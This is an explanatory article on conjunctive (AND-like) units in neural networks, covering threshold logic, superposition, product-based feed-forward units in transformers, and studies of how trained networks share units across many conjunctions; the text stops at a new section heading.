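# Training neural networks to use AND-like units, and making those units interpretable

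## What a conjunctive unit is

A conjunctive unit is an element of a neural network that responds strongly only when several conditions all hold, like a logical AND. In a language model, such a unit might respond to a verb with a plural subject but stay near zero for a verb with a singular subject or for a plural noun. A disjunctive unit, like a logical OR, responds when any one of its conditions holds. The conditions a unit combines are called its operands.

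The main reason to build such units on purpose is that a person can read and check a statement like "A and B". Working out what the many numbers in a trained network compute is slow and uncertain.

### A weighted sum, a bias and a nonlinearity

A unit takes in several numbers and gives out one. (Many papers call units neurons. Rojas (1996), in *Neural Networks*, avoids the word because a biological neuron is so much more complicated.) The computation has two steps. The unit first multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias:

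z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then passes z through a fixed function, called the nonlinearity or activation function. The simplest choice is a step function, which gives 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Without some nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

The oldest units of this kind, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, had no adjustable weights at all. Every signal was 0 or 1, and a unit fired when the number of active inputs reached its threshold. Rojas shows that two inputs with a threshold of 2 give AND, and with a threshold of 1 give OR. A threshold is just a bias with its sign flipped, and it need not be a whole number. Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021), in *Logical Activation Functions*, put it halfway between the cases it has to separate, with both weights equal to 1:

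| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Bias −1.5 | AND | Bias −0.5 | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The weights are the same in both cases, so only the bias separates AND from OR. Someone who inspects a unit's incoming weights can tell which inputs matter to it but not whether it computes AND or OR. If training moves the bias by 1, an AND turns into an OR with no change in the weights.

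A negative weight lets a unit negate an input. With weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, z is positive only when x₁ is present and x₂ is absent, so the unit computes x₁ AND NOT x₂.

### More than two inputs

With n inputs of weight 1, the sum is the number of inputs present. A bias of −(k − ½) then gives "at least k of n". This is an AND of all n inputs when k = n, with a bias of −(n − ½), and an OR when k = 1, with a bias of −½.

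An early practical use of this recipe was KBANN, a program that turned hand-written rules about DNA sequences into a network and then trained it on examples. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik gave every required condition a weight ω and every forbidden condition a weight −ω. They set the threshold at (P − ½)ω for a rule with P required conditions, and at ω/2 for an OR. Their units used the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and they found that ω = 4 worked well. An AND whose conditions all hold then has z = 2 and an output of about 0.88. If one condition fails, z drops to −2 and the output to about 0.12.

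Units can also fall in the middle of the scale. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. After they average similar weights, three inputs (A, C and F) have weight 6.1 and the other four have weight 1.1. One heavy input and all four light ones total 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two heavy inputs alone total 12.2. The light inputs therefore never affect the outcome, and the unit computes "at least 2 of A, C and F". Towell and Shavlik designed their extraction method around rules of this form because they kept finding them in trained networks. A unit with a few strong weights is therefore not necessarily an AND.

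An AND of many inputs is fragile. Its threshold has to fall between n − 1 and n, and this gap stays at 1 as the total grows, so it shrinks from half of the total for two inputs to a hundredth for a hundred. Suppose the threshold is halfway, at n − ½, and each present input arrives as 0.9 instead of 1. Six inputs then add up to 5.4, which is below the threshold of 5.5, so the unit stays off although every input is present. In general, a shortfall of ε on every input is harmless only while nε is less than ½. Scaling up the weights doesn't help, because the threshold has to scale with them. An OR has the opposite weakness, since many absent inputs that are each slightly above 0 can add up to as much as one present input.

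A single unit also cannot compute some rules, whatever its weights. Suppose a unit should fire if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all present, or if inputs 4, 5, 6 and 7 are all present. Towell and Shavlik point out that no bias makes the unit fire for both groups and stay off for every mixture of them. If each group's weights sum to more than the threshold θ, then all seven weights sum to more than 2θ. Now split the seven inputs into two mixed sets, say {1, 3, 4, 7} and {2, 5, 6}. At least one set's weights must sum to more than θ, so the unit fires for a combination that satisfies neither rule. KBANN avoids this problem by giving each conjunction its own unit and joining them with an OR unit in the next layer. Logicians call an OR of ANDs disjunctive normal form.

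### Graded inputs

So far every input has been 0 or 1, or close to it. Inside most modern networks an input can be any number, and a single weighted sum then computes AND poorly. We can see this by giving the AND unit from the table above, which has a bias of −1.5, a GELU nonlinearity, the smooth threshold that many language models use. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so its output is near zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive.

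| x₁ | x₂ | z | GELU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

An input of 2 with the other operand absent produces exactly the same output as two operands that are both present. An input of 3 on its own drives the unit four times as hard as the genuine conjunction does. Meanwhile two operands that are both moderately present leave the unit off. Negation breaks in the same way: x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 is positive at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, although x₂ is there. (The original McCulloch–Pitts unit was stricter on this point, because one active inhibitory input forced its output to 0 whatever the others did.)

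Lowe and colleagues note that no choice of weights can make a linear unit positive exactly when both inputs are positive. The inputs for which z is positive fill one side of a straight line, but the inputs for which both operands are present fill a corner. As long as x₁ has a positive weight, a large enough x₁ makes up for the absence of x₂. A sharper nonlinearity doesn't help either, because it acts on the sum, from which each operand's contribution can no longer be recovered.

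How much this matters depends on the values a network produces. Towell and Shavlik found that the units in their trained networks stayed near 0 or 1, so it was fair to read them as logical rules. But those networks started out as logical rules, and Towell and Shavlik warn that randomly configured networks violate the assumption that units stay near 0 or 1. Almost all networks today start from random weights. The alternative is to change how the unit combines its inputs, for instance by squeezing each operand into the range 0 to 1 and multiplying, so that an absent operand makes the product zero.

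### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

The operands of a useful conjunctive unit should be meaningful. Each should stand for what is usually called a "feature", a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the word is a verb". The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and doesn't firmly commit to any. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a purely geometric definition and treats whether a given feature means anything to a person as a separate, empirical question.

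Elhage and colleagues think of features as directions. The state of a layer with m units is a list of m numbers, and each feature adds its own pattern to that list, in proportion to how strongly the feature is present. If the pattern involves only one unit, that unit can be named after the feature. The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which makes single-unit directions special and gives some reason to expect such patterns. But many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

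A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, it stored extra ones in directions that were not at right angles. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active. Rare features interfere less often because they are seldom active together, and a nonlinearity with a negative bias can filter out small amounts of noise. Superposition remains a hypothesis about why units in large networks are polysemantic. Features can also be spread across units without outnumbering them.

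Superposition causes two problems for a conjunctive unit. An operand that reads a shared direction may mean "a verb, or a date, or a closing bracket", and an AND of two such mixtures is hard to describe even if the unit computes it perfectly. Interference also reduces the already narrow gap between n − 1 and n.

### The transformer's feed-forward layer

Most recent work on conjunctive units concerns the transformer, the design behind current large language models. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list is called the residual stream because each layer adds its output to these numbers instead of replacing them. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. To detect a verb with a plural subject, for example, attention would first have to bring the information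 that the subject is plural to the verb. A feed-forward unit could then combine it with the information that the token is a verb.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, writes the standard layer as

FFN(x) = Wₒ GELU(W_in x)

leaving out the biases. In the 125-million-parameter model that Oskin uses as a baseline, x is the 768 numbers of the residual stream at one position, and the layer has 3,072 hidden units. Each row of W_in holds the incoming weights of one unit. The matching column of Wₒ is what that unit writes: a pattern of 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the unit's output. With 12 layers, the model has 36,864 of these units. Each of them is a smooth threshold on one weighted sum, so each has the trouble with graded inputs described above.

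### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Someone who calls a conjunctive unit interpretable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

People who call a conjunctive unit interpretable may mean that its rule is known, so a reader can state how the unit combines its operands, whatever those operands turn out to be. Finding the rule for an ordinary GELU unit takes investigation, since the same weights can give AND, OR or something in between. Oskin instead builds the rule into the design by replacing some of the hidden units with products, A·B for "A and B" and A·(1 − B) for "A and not B", where A and B each lie between 0 and 1. A follow-up, *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026), argues that superposition now affects only whether the operands have a single meaning, which is "a strictly smaller problem". That seems right, but the remaining problem is still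 large, because Oskin found that most operands were polysemantic. A unit with a known formula may also fail to combine its operands in practice. For example, if B is 0.5 for every input, A·B is just half of A.

A second meaning is that someone can say in words what each operand detects, and that this name is reliable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) splits reliability into whether the named concept matches what the unit computes and whether a different set of test inputs would yield the same name. Bounded operands are easier to name because a value between 0 and 1 can be read as the degree to which a feature is present, while an unbounded value has no natural scale or zero point. It also helps if an operand is crisp, meaning that its values are mostly near 0 or 1. Oskin counts a value as crisp when it lies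 within 0.1 of either. Crispness is not enough on its own, because an operand stuck at 0 is crisp but detects nothing.

In the strongest sense, a unit is interpretable if switching it off or forcing it on changes the network's output in the way its name implies. Names usually come from looking at the inputs that activate a unit, but Joshi and colleagues stress that a description can predict when a feature activates without confirming that the feature has any causal role. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this stronger requirement in its definition of an inherently interpretable model. The explanation must predict, before an intervention, how the model's score for an output will change, and the observed change must match that prediction to within a fixed tolerance.

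One unit in Oskin's first paper has operands that can be roughly named, but the name is a poor guide to what happens when the unit is removed. The unit is in the first layer, and its rule is known by design. Operand A fires on about 8.5% of tokens, mostly very frequent ones such as commas, line breaks and "the", and operand B separates these from content words such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo". (The name is only rough, because A must also fire on some content words for B to have anything to separate.) Removing the unit's output barely changed the model's next-token predictions, by less than 0.001 nats, the unit of the training loss. The model does use the named feature, since removing the whole function-versus-content direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much harm as removing a random direction of equal size. Oskin's explanation is that many units carry the same feature, so losing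 any one of them hardly matters. Anyone testing for a predictable effect therefore has to specify in advance whether the test acts on a single unit or on the direction that many units share.

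## Deciding whether conjunctions are the right target

A unit that multiplies bounded operands computes AND, but whether a network should have many such units is a separate question. A designer who pushes units toward AND, through the loss or the units' form, uses capacity that could have gone to ORs and other rules.

### What a reader learns when a unit fires

Suppose two features, A and B, occur independently, each in 5% of inputs. Both are present in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs, so an AND unit fires on one input in 400. At least one is present in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of inputs, so an OR unit fires on about one in ten. Seeing the AND unit fire is much more informative, because both features must then be present. If the OR unit fires, A has about a 51% chance (0.05/0.0975) of being present, as does B, and the chance that both are present is below 3%.

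| Event | How often | Chance that A is present | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND fires | 0.25% | 100% | 8.64 bits |
| AND stays silent | 99.75% | 4.8% | 0.004 bits |
| OR fires | 9.75% | 51% | 3.36 bits |
| OR stays silent | 90.25% | 0% | 0.15 bits |

The last column is log₂(1/p), where p is how often the event happens. Because each unit's output depends only on A and B, this is also how much the event reveals about them.

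The AND's advantage disappears if we average over all inputs. It almost never fires, and we learn almost nothing when it doesn't, so it provides 0.025 bits per input, compared with 0.46 for the OR. The two features together carry 0.57 bits, so the OR alone conveys about 80% of that information. A designer who wanted each unit to carry as much information as possible would therefore choose the OR. The argument for the AND is only that a single firing is easy to interpret.

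An AND firing is more informative than an OR not firing only if the features are rare. When an OR doesn't fire, A and B are both absent, which is itself a conjunction (flipping signs turns one gate into the other), but this is uninformative when absence is common. If each feature were independently present in 95% of inputs, the AND would fire on 90.25% of them and the OR would fail to fire on 0.25%, so the OR not firing would be more informative. At 50%, the two are equally informative. Rarity is plausible for a feature like "closing bracket of a nested list" but not for "the text is in English", and an AND with a feature that is nearly always present is nearly the same as the other feature alone.

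The argument also assumes that people pay attention to a unit only when it fires. They mostly do, because an inactive unit adds nothing to the residual stream.

Assuming that features are independent is a stronger assumption than it looks, because one feature can imply or exclude another. Every picture of a Labrador is a picture of a dog, so a "dog AND Labrador" unit fires on the same pictures as a "Labrador" unit. If two features never occur together, their AND never fires.

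An older argument for ANDs comes from neuroscience. Barlow (1969) held that the central puzzle of pattern recognition is how a system avoids responding to stimuli that contain only some of a pattern's features. An AND rejects these partial matches, which an OR would accept. But a strict AND over a dog's features also rejects a dog half hidden behind a fence, where an "at least k of n" unit would do better.

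### Sparsity without a penalty

When units fire rarely, a reader has fewer of them to explain on any one input. Researchers often encourage this with a sparsity penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the units' activity and whose strength has to be tuned. Conjunctions should be sparse without this penalty. If n independent operands are each present with probability p, their AND fires with probability pⁿ. For example, if each operand is present on 20% of inputs, the AND of two fires on 4% of inputs and the AND of three fires on 0.8%.

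Oskin found that this holds when training attention layers. The sparsity penalty made a single bounded value selective, but conjunctive units did better with only a crispness penalty, which pushes each operand toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Adding the sparsity penalty made the operands so sparse that the units rarely fired.

But a conjunctive unit can be sparse for reasons that have little to do with the conjunction. Oskin measured the average operand values in the feed-forward layers of the first model:

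| Layer | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of A·B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.484 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.501 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.508 | 0.013 |

In every row the product averages about half of A. The second operand, B, therefore halved the activity, and the rest of the sparsity came from A itself being small. Oskin concludes that B had stopped carrying information in the deeper layers and sat near 0.5. B could also average 0.5 by being fully on half the time, but its contribution to sparsity would be the same.

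The design may explain the imbalance. Each operand pair feeds two units, A·B and A·(1 − B), so a rarely active A makes both sparse. A rarely active B would make only A·B sparse and leave A·(1 − B) roughly equal to A. In this model, a plain bounded unit that used A alone would therefore have been nearly as sparse.

### Specific concepts from general ones

A conjunction can turn two broad features into a narrow one, which can be described by combining their descriptions. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces several examples of specific features built from general ones in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One unit detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. A reader who knows which units detect windows and wheels can guess what this unit responds to before seeing any images that activate it.

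It is less clear whether the car unit is really an AND. Like any threshold on a weighted sum, it might fire on strong evidence of wheels alone. Showing which parts excite a unit doesn't establish that it needs all of them. Olah and colleagues also found that the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mostly detect dogs, so later layers may not keep a clean conjunction separate.

Conjunctions can help with polysemantic operands if the operands overlap in the right way. Suppose A and B each respond to five unrelated features, with exactly one in common, and each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs. When A fires, the shared feature is present only about 20% of the time. When both fire, it's present about 87% of the time, because the other features rarely coincide. If A and B have no feature in common, 25 different pairs can activate the AND. (Olah and colleagues make the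 same count for the connection between two units with five meanings each.) Using a product doesn't by itself make the helpful kind of overlap more likely.

There are also specific concepts that no intersection captures. A toy gun isn't a gun.

### Recognising an object in any pose

A network that recognises dogs has to recognise them facing left and facing right, and an AND of the two would almost never fire. InceptionV1 uses a pattern that Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". Over three layers, it keeps two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, that inhibit each other. The early steps look like conjunctions. For example, units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. The last step is an OR, with units that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

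ORs can be readable in language models too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. They found that one model uses a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections to pick the quotation mark that closes a string. One of the circuit's two feed-forward units is positive for either kind of opening quote, which makes it an OR. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. The first unit is easy to understand because "a quote of either kind" is a natural category.

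An OR is a problem when its cases have nothing in common, as in the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues treat such polysemantic units as a special case of units that respond to several different things, a group that also includes the dog-head unit. The two units differ in whether their cases share a meaning, which a loss term computed from activations alone can't detect. Penalizing ORs would therefore suppress useful invariance along with polysemantic units.

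A layer of AND units can still produce ORs. Its output matrix sums the units' contributions, so if one unit detects a left-facing head, another detects a right-facing head, and both add the same pattern to the output, later layers receive the OR. The pattern doubles if both units fire at once, but that is rare in this example. Each operand of an AND unit is also a squashed weighted sum, which computes an OR if its bias is right. Anyone interpreting the network therefore has to look for ORs in the output weights or inside the operands.

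### Too many combinations and too few examples

A thousand features make 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. If each unit represented one combination, the 36,864 hidden units in Oskin's baseline model could cover about 7% of the pairs or 0.02% of the triples. Allowing "A and not B" as well as "A and B" triples the number of two-feature rules.

A network doesn't need most of these, though. If A and B together raise the score of some next word by the sum of what each adds alone, two single-feature units are enough. A conjunction is worth a unit only when the joint effect differs from that sum. The choice between "is" and "are" is a good candidate, since a plural subject matters a great deal where a verb is due and much less elsewhere. A network can also build triples in stages, by using one layer's pair as an input to a conjunction in the next. How many of the half million pairs are worth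 a unit has to be measured, and will differ between tasks.

Units that rarely fire are harder to name. Each of Oskin's training batches contains 32,768 tokens. If operands are independent and each is present in 1% of tokens, an AND of two operands fires about three times per batch, and an AND of three fires about once in 30 batches. Collecting 100 examples of the three-operand AND would mean searching about 100 million tokens. A unit that fires this rarely also has few examples to learn from during training.

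Naming the operands separately avoids much of this problem, because each one fires 10,000 times in a million tokens. The reader can then predict what the conjunction detects and test the prediction on inputs made for that purpose, much as Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors on synthetic images. This works for a product unit but not for a GELU unit, which has no separate operand values. Errors in the names compound, however. If each operand's name is right for 90% of its firings and the errors are independent, the joint name is right for 81% of a pair's firings and 73% of a triple's.

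### What readable units cost in performance

The best-known warning against training for readable units comes from image classifiers. Units in these networks often prefer one class, such as cats, and researchers had long used such preferences to explain what a network does. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need them. For each unit they computed a selectivity index,

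SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average over all the others. (They also added a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

The index is differentiable, so they could put it into the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average SI)

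A positive α raises selectivity during training and a negative α lowers it. They left out the final layer, which has to be selective for classes, and ran every setting with 20 random seeds. Lowering selectivity did surprisingly little harm:

| Network and dataset | Reduction in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
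| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5 times | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | about 20 times | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 5 times | fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 10 times | fell by about 1% |

Raising selectivity hurt all three networks. In ResNet18, accuracy dropped significantly even at the weakest setting and fell to about 25% at α = 5.

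Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two other explanations for their results. As the low-selectivity penalty grew, even the most selective combination of units they could find became less selective, so class selectivity had not just shifted from single units to combinations. Most units were also still active on at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had already fallen. This ruled out sparsity as the cause of the drop, which they had to check because a unit that is inactive on almost all inputs can have a high selectivity index.

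Lower selectivity did have a drawback that test accuracy doesn't measure. In a plain-language account of the research, Meta AI (2020) reported that lower selectivity made networks more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to images altered to fool them.

Timing also mattered. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data and then fell. Strongly suppressing selectivity from the start lowered final accuracy, but the same suppression from the second pass onward made almost no difference. Strongly raising selectivity during the first four passes also lowered accuracy.

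These experiments count against forcing units to match the network's final answer, but they are less informative about conjunctions. A wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity is low, yet it's easy to name and makes a good input to a conjunction. Pushing it toward a single class would remove a general feature that later layers use to build specific ones. Both studies also cover only image classifiers. More generally, they show that a readable property can appear in ordinary networks without being necessary, and that adding more of it can do damage.

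*Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, calls the question of whether to encourage units with a single meaning "unsettled" and cites results on both sides. The results depend largely on what is restricted during training. When Gao and colleagues restricted the number of nonzero weights, the circuits for simple tasks became about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same training loss. However, their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed model size, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits but worse predictions.

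*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of ordinary models. But the approach has not scaled far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still puts the limit at tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A milder training pressure can leave performance nearly unchanged. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the overlap between feature directions. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems did not change significantly.

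None of these pressures favours ANDs in particular, so Oskin's models are the closest test. In the first model, product units took up a quarter of each feed-forward layer's budget. After two passes through the data, it almost matched the GELU baseline on perplexity, a measure of prediction error (18.36 against 18.32). It scored lower than the baseline on BLiMP, a test of grammar (79.0% against 82.3%), and that gap had widened since the first pass. Although the design includes an explicit NOT, some of the model's largest losses were on words like "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative context.

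Oskin traces the gap to a simple identity:

A·B + A·(1 − B) = A

The two units built from one operand pair therefore provide one plain feature, A, and one product, while two GELU units with the same number of parameters provide two plain features. Oskin argues that predicting text mostly requires plain features and benefits little from products. On a parity task, where products are useful, the same kind of unit outperformed GELU.

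The effect of an added training penalty depends heavily on its design. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that, in a model built entirely from bounded operands, a crispness penalty on the feed-forward operands turned most of them into dead constants. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from 153 to 240. Adding a second term, which penalises any operand that varies too little, brought perplexity down to 144.

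That second term could in principle penalize rare detectors, but Oskin set the minimum variance at 0.003, and even a feature present in 1% of tokens is above that, at 0.0099. The AND from the 5% example is just below the minimum, at 0.0025, but isn't penalized because the term applies to the operands, not their product.

The same paper reports a test in which each unit of a language model could blend its set operation with a GELU in any proportion, starting at about 90% set operation. With no pressure either way, the average set-operation share fell to 51%. A light penalty on the GELU share raised it to 59%, and both grammar and last-word prediction improved. These are single training runs, so small differences could be noise, but they suggest that prediction alone doesn't favour pure conjunctions and that a mild push toward them need not hurt performance.

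### When conjunctions are a sensible target

Conjunctive units seem worth training for when:

- Each operand is rare, but not so rare that the pair almost never fires. Two independent operands at 5% coincide 2,500 times in a million tokens, and two at 0.5% only 25 times.
- The operands sometimes occur together, and neither implies the other.
- Their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects.
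- A person can name each operand on its own.
- The network keeps some other way to compute ORs and plain features.

A designer can check the first three conditions on an ordinary trained network before building anything, by choosing candidate features, counting how often they occur together, and comparing the effect of removing both with the effects of removing each one alone. The third condition seems the most likely to fail in language models, so it makes sense to test it first.

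## How ordinary networks already compute conjunctions

Ordinary networks compute many conjunctions without special units, but they rarely compute each one in a single unit. In small networks that researchers have fully analyzed, several units work together to compute each AND, and each unit contributes to several ANDs. A unit designed to compute ANDs should be easier to interpret, without losing too much of the benefit of sharing units.

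Most of the research uses ReLU, a nonlinearity that outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is exactly their AND. A layer could therefore use one ReLU unit per AND. Such a layer would be easy for a person to read, but it couldn't compute more ANDs than it has units.

### How units share the work

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call their account of this sharing "feature channel coding". In their example, one layer computes three ANDs: x₃ AND x₆, x₂ AND x₄, and x₇ AND x₉. Inputs 3 and 6 both connect to units 4 and 10, with weight 1, and to no other units. Units 4 and 10 are the code for x₃ AND x₆. Both have a bias of −1, so each computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). When both inputs are present, both units output 1, and the next layer can detect the AND by adding their outputs.

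Using two units for one AND is wasteful unless codes overlap. The codes for the other two ANDs share unit 2, which therefore receives x₂, x₄, x₇ and x₉. Unit 2 fires when x₂ and x₇ are both present, even though neither AND is true. This interference activates only one unit of each code, whereas a true AND activates every unit in its code.

A slightly larger example shows how overlap saves units. Suppose we have 24 inputs in 12 pairs and want the AND of each pair. From only nine units, we can choose 12 codes of three units each so that no two codes share more than one unit. We then read each AND by averaging the outputs of its three units:

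| Inputs present | Lowest reading for a true AND | Highest reading for a false AND |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The scheme fails at four inputs because one may come from the AND's own pair and three from other pairs. The first input cancels the bias on all three of the AND's units, and each of the others can then add 1 to a different unit. So nine units compute 12 ANDs correctly as long as no more than three inputs are present. Longer codes tolerate more inputs, because if each code has c units and any two codes still share at most one, the readout for a false AND is at most (s − 1)/c when s inputs are present.

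### What trained networks learn

Adler and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds such codes. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output to compute a random OR of eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. Each of the 30,000 training examples had between two and six inputs present.

A pattern appeared in the seemingly meaningless raw weights when the two inputs of each AND were placed side by side and only the units with positive output weights were kept. On those units, the two inputs had almost identical weights, and the biases were clearly negative. For example, inputs 3 and 11, which belong to the same AND, both had positive weights on the same six units. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different ANDs, shared only two such units, so together they produced a much weaker signal.

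The units with negative output weights instead tended to give the two inputs of an AND weights of opposite sign, so they fired when one input was present without the other and lowered the output. Someone who examined only the six coding units would miss this part of how the network rejects these near misses.

The network had twice as many hidden units as ANDs, enough to give each AND its own unit. It still used overlapping codes, with unit 4 serving four different ANDs. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds an overlapping arrangement first because such arrangements far outnumber non-overlapping ones. They haven't tested this explanation, but the result suggests that spare units alone won't make a network separate its conjunctions.

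The formula can also be recovered from the codes in the first-layer weights alone. The method takes the absolute value of every weight, then pairs each input with the one whose values correlate most strongly with its own. Absolute values help because partners have matching signs on some units and opposite signs on others. Adler and colleagues tried ten random formulas for each combination of layer size and training-set size. With enough training data, the method almost always recovered the whole formula. It needed about as much data as the network needed to do well on new inputs, so it worked only once the network had learned the formula. The method also relies on knowing in advance that every input has exactly one partner, which nobody knows about a language model's features.

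One experiment tested when codes break down by making the formulas harder while keeping the network the same size. Each network had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units. Each formula was an OR of 2 to 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs. Errors began when the number of clauses roughly reached the number of hidden units.

Counting the available weights explains why. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 hidden units has 1,024 weights. About half of the units have positive output weights, and about half of the weights into those units are positive, which leaves 256. A unit needs four of these weights to code for a clause, one for each input, so there is room for 64 codings, or two for each of 32 clauses. The trained networks averaged almost exactly two codings per clause. At all three sizes, errors started to accumulate when the average fell to between 1.5 and 2, and the networks showed no sign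 of a fallback method, which the paper calls a "Plan B".

This evidence is correlational, because Adler and colleagues didn't damage the codes to see whether errors followed. These networks also stopped working at about one AND per unit, so they don't show that training can fit more ANDs than there are units. With two inputs per clause, networks could handle many more clauses, because codes can then overlap more.

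### Computing every pair at once

A forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, posed the question of how far sharing could go in principle as the "Universal AND" problem. There are m features, each present or absent, with at most s present at once. A single layer has to make the AND of every pair readable as a weighted sum of its units' outputs, to within some error ε. The problem extends beyond ANDs because any logical rule is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, "x OR y" is x + y − (x AND y).

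*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) expands on the post and adds proofs. In its construction, each unit connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are present. To read the AND of two features, we average the outputs of all the units that connect to both.

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 features and 10,000 units, and each feature connects to each unit with probability 0.05. Any two features then share about 25 units (10,000 × 0.05²). If only those two features are present, all 25 units output 1. If one of them is present with two other features, each of the other two connects to about 5% of the 25 units, so the units output 0.1 on average instead of 0. The 10,000 units can therefore give usable readings for 499,500 ANDs, one for each pair of features.

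This layer would be very hard to understand because each unit connects to about 50 features, so any of 1,225 pairs can make it fire. The scheme also depends on few features being present at once. If 20 are present, the readout for an AND with only one operand present is about 0.95, nearly the same as for a true AND when no other features are present.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed s and large enough m, a width proportional to log⁸(m)/ε² is enough. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, which is about m²/2. When the layer's input features are already in superposition, the required width rises to roughly √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

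These statements are about very large m and are a poor guide to real sizes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that log⁸(m) is about 25 billion for a million features. An error of 0.1 would multiply that by 100, to 2.5 trillion. A million features have only 500 billion pairs, so the formula, taken literally, requires more units than the one-unit-per-AND design. My example above does better because it only requires typical readings to be good, while the theorem covers every pair and every allowed input.

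The amount a layer can compute is also limited. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider an architecture whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs. Specifying the list takes about m′ log m′ bits. If n units have about n² weights and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). So n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n chosen ANDs, although they can store a number of features exponential in n. The construction from Hänni and colleagues doesn't violate this limit because, as Shi and colleagues explain, "all pairs" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute.

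Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights also makes every pairwise AND readable, which may be the most important result for interpretability. Therefore, if a researcher trains a simple classifier on a layer and it can detect "A and B", this doesn't show that the network uses that conjunction, or even that it learned it.

### A trained network that uses every unit for every AND

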